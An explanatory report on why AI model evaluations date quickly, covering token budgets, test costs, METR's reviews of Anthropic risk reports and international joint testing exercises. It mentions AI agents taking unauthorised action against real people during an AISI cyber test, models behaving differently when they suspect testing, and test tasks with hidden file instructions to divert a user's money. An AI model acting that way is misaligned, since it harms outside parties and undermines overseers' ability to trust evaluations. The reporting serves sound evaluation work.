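Testers run an AI model through software called a harness, which gives the model its task, lets it use tools and passes back the results. The choice of harness can change the score substantially. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark recorded 62.7% for Astra with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used a "Provider Adapter". OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure. A government team that reuses last year's harness might therefore get a low score and wrongly conclude that the model is weak.

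Test results can go out of date even when a model's name stays the same. Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

### The warning about cheap tests

Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on each task. Until late 2025 the cap made little difference to cyber tests, because models soon got stuck and a bigger budget mostly added cost. But in March 2026 AISI reported that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed.

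On 3 July 2026, MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* reported a broader warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which gives the details, measures cyber ability by the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. No model could finish one cyber range, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

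The token budget also affected the estimate of how fast AI was improving. At 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million. The institute's forecasts had already gone out of date twice. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

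The research behind the warning covers more than hacking. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models on seven benchmarks. They raised the compute caps, let a model replace its earlier work with a summary when it ran out of memory, and allowed repeated answers. More compute helped a lot with cybersecurity, mathematics and some programming tasks but hardly at all with medical questions.

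In the cyber tests, the model got automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. Hackers normally find that out too, so this is fairly realistic, but the scores could overstate a model's ability in work where nobody can quickly check the answer. A low-budget score is still useful because it indicates what a criminal with little money could do.

### What a test run costs

The institute's suite of narrow cyber tasks illustrates how many tokens testing can use. It has 71 tasks, and the researchers ran each five times, for a total of 355 runs. A model could use up to 17.75 billion tokens across those runs with a limit of 50 million per run, or about 0.89 billion with a limit of 2.5 million.

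Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model's prices per million tokens as $10 for input and $50 for output. Input that the system has already stored costs 90% less, and storing it in the first place costs 25% more. Suppose, as an invented but plausible mix, that 90% of tokens are stored input, 8% are new input and 2% are output. A million tokens then cost

(0.90 × $1) + (0.08 × $12.50) + (0.02 × $50) = $2.90

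The full run would cost up to about $51,000, compared with $2,600 with the smaller cap. Without stored input, the $51,000 maximum would rise to about $192,000. Actual costs could be lower because a run stops when the model solves the task. These figures exclude staff time.

$51,000 is a small sum for an institute with £66 million a year. But testing one model a month this way would cost about $620,000 a year, nearly 6% of the American centre's $11 million budget, and would cover only one set of tasks in one field. A regulator with a pilot grant could probably afford one such test.

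The amount of work a token cap allows also changes between model generations. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as its predecessor but used about a third as many tokens on coding tasks. A tester who keeps the same cap lets the newer model do more work and pays more for it.

### Reading the results

In October 2026, three METR researchers checked Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the claim was probably right for the models of July 2026, but were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

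They also thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. That conclusion goes out of date as models improve, so an official who took reassurance from the review would need to revisit it with every major release.

Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different part of the same company document, on the risk that AI could speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This judgement came almost four months after the date it applied to, and Anthropic had released two newer models in September.

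Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test has become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### What ages more slowly

Individual tests, scores and token caps may last a few months, but software for running tests lasts longer. AI Security Institute staff published Inspect, open-source software that runs a model through a set of tasks and scores the answers. McFadyen and colleagues used it in 2026 for their main experiment, including its standard method for summarising long runs. Although the problems and models were new, the researchers did not have to build the testing software again. METR has also released its own platform, Hawk, as open-source software, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

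Agreements for access to unreleased models can also cover one generation after another, but their terms matter too. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it did not do so or remove anything. For the November review, Anthropic shared extensive private data. It could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removal and whether it affected the findings. The British institute, AISI, continues to add agreements, and its list of recent work includes one with Microsoft from May 2026 on testing high-risk abilities. These agreements are voluntary, so a company could end one much sooner than a test would stop being useful.

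Secure facilities need upkeep as AI agents change. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, during a routine cyber test in July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Controls that had been adequate for earlier agents were too weak for the newer ones. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design, and could resume most of its work.

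Trained judgement may last longest, because it includes knowing when a test has stopped working. It is also the hardest to measure.

### Joint exercises as pilots

Since 2024 an international network of government AI institutes has run three joint testing exercises, which were themselves pilots. The participants cared more about learning how to test together than about the scores.

Between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks, in what their network called a "proof-of-concept". They knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to be informative, but accepted this because the exercise was a rehearsal. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the three teams' results on primary-school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. After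 sharing code and reading one another's records, the teams traced the gap to token limits and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the others.

The teams also ran two testing programs side by side, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, and the teams concluded that they needed help from native speakers.

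Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, and Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the EU also took part. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) introduced it in February 2025. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes it as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

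By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing AI agents, which use tools as well as answer questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information. In some, the agent was told to do something harmful. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained hidden instructions, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The teams adapted many tasks from existing benchmarks, wrote simulated tools to prevent real harm, and translated the material into eight languages. Britain led a separate strand on hacking.

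Seah and colleagues report that they reused the grading method from the language exercise, in which a model grades the answers and people check the grades, but with two grading models instead of one. They also translated the instructions to the models and asked the human checkers to record more about the quality of each answer. The tasks were almost entirely different, so the network reused its method but not the earlier test.

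Participation has been uneven. The United States helped run the 2024 exercise but is not listed as a participant in the next two. Smaller bodies may also have learned less than the leaders. Singapore ran the main agent tests and led the analysis, while most others translated, checked and interpreted results in their own languages. The EU's AI Office got more practice because it was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nobody has reported whether each member could now run such a test alone.

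### Two calendars

Suppose a regulator wins money in April 2025 to learn how to test frontier models. It spends until the end of July hiring people and buying software, tests models from August to January, and publishes what it learned at the end of April 2026.

McFadyen and colleagues list 12 models that Anthropic and OpenAI released over those 13 months. Two came out while the regulator was preparing, six during the testing, and four while it was writing up. The regulator would probably have chosen its token cap in summer 2025, and the models that made such caps misleading began to arrive in November. If it never revisited that decision, its published advice would have recommended a method that the British institute had warned against a month earlier.

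Real trials have kept very different calendars. The table applies the same rate, roughly one release a month, to each.

| Trial | Start | Lessons published | Months | Releases at one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint exercise on Llama | October 2024 | November 2024 | Under 2 | 1 or 2 |
| METR's pilot inside four AI companies | February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 | 3 |
| British Copilot trial | September 2024 | June 2025 | 8 | 8 |
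| AI and Digital Hub | November 2023 | October 2025 | 23 | 23 |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that limited its assessment to one month. The Copilot trial and the Hub did not test frontier models, so the table shows only how long governments take to learn from a trial. It also leaves out earlier delays, such as the ten months some Pioneer Fund projects waited to begin. Xavier recommends that public bodies review their AI oversight every three or six months. At this rate of release, even a quarterly review would need to cover three new models.

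Counting releases exaggerates the problem somewhat. Although the list covers only two developers, it includes specialised coding versions, and many new models are only slightly better than their predecessors. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Astra's predecessor. A tester could reasonably skip some releases, but would have to know which ones to skip.

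### Whether general skill carries over

The counter-argument is that a good tester learns things that apply to any model, such as how to spot a faulty scoring program, when to distrust a low score and how to compare a new system with older ones. On this view, when a test is no longer useful, the team has some extra work to do but is still competent.

Some evidence suggests that experience in testing AI models stays useful as the models improve. METR's hardest tasks could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. But because METR knew how earlier models had progressed, it could still judge, with a little extra information from Anthropic, that the new model was roughly on trend and probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. AISI, the British institute, has tested models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results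 into trends that a new team could not have produced.

The institute also corrected its own method. Models that could use large budgets began to appear in November 2025, and it published its first warning about four months later, in March 2026. It now tests at several budgets and is trying to predict large-budget results from small-budget runs. It found that the number of tokens an agent needs is roughly proportional to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long should therefore need about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, which gives testers a starting point for setting budgets for future models. The institute warns that this relationship may change as models become more efficient.

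All of this evidence comes from specialist teams that test models constantly. It supports a standing team more than it supports a pilot, whose members would have gone back to other work before the four months were up.

Skill probably carries over better in some fields than in others. In a hacking test the model either breaks in or does not, so testers find out when their assumptions are wrong. They get much less feedback when judging whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that a good score may only mean the model learned in training to do well on the benchmark. A tester could spend years on such questions without learning which of their judgements were wrong.
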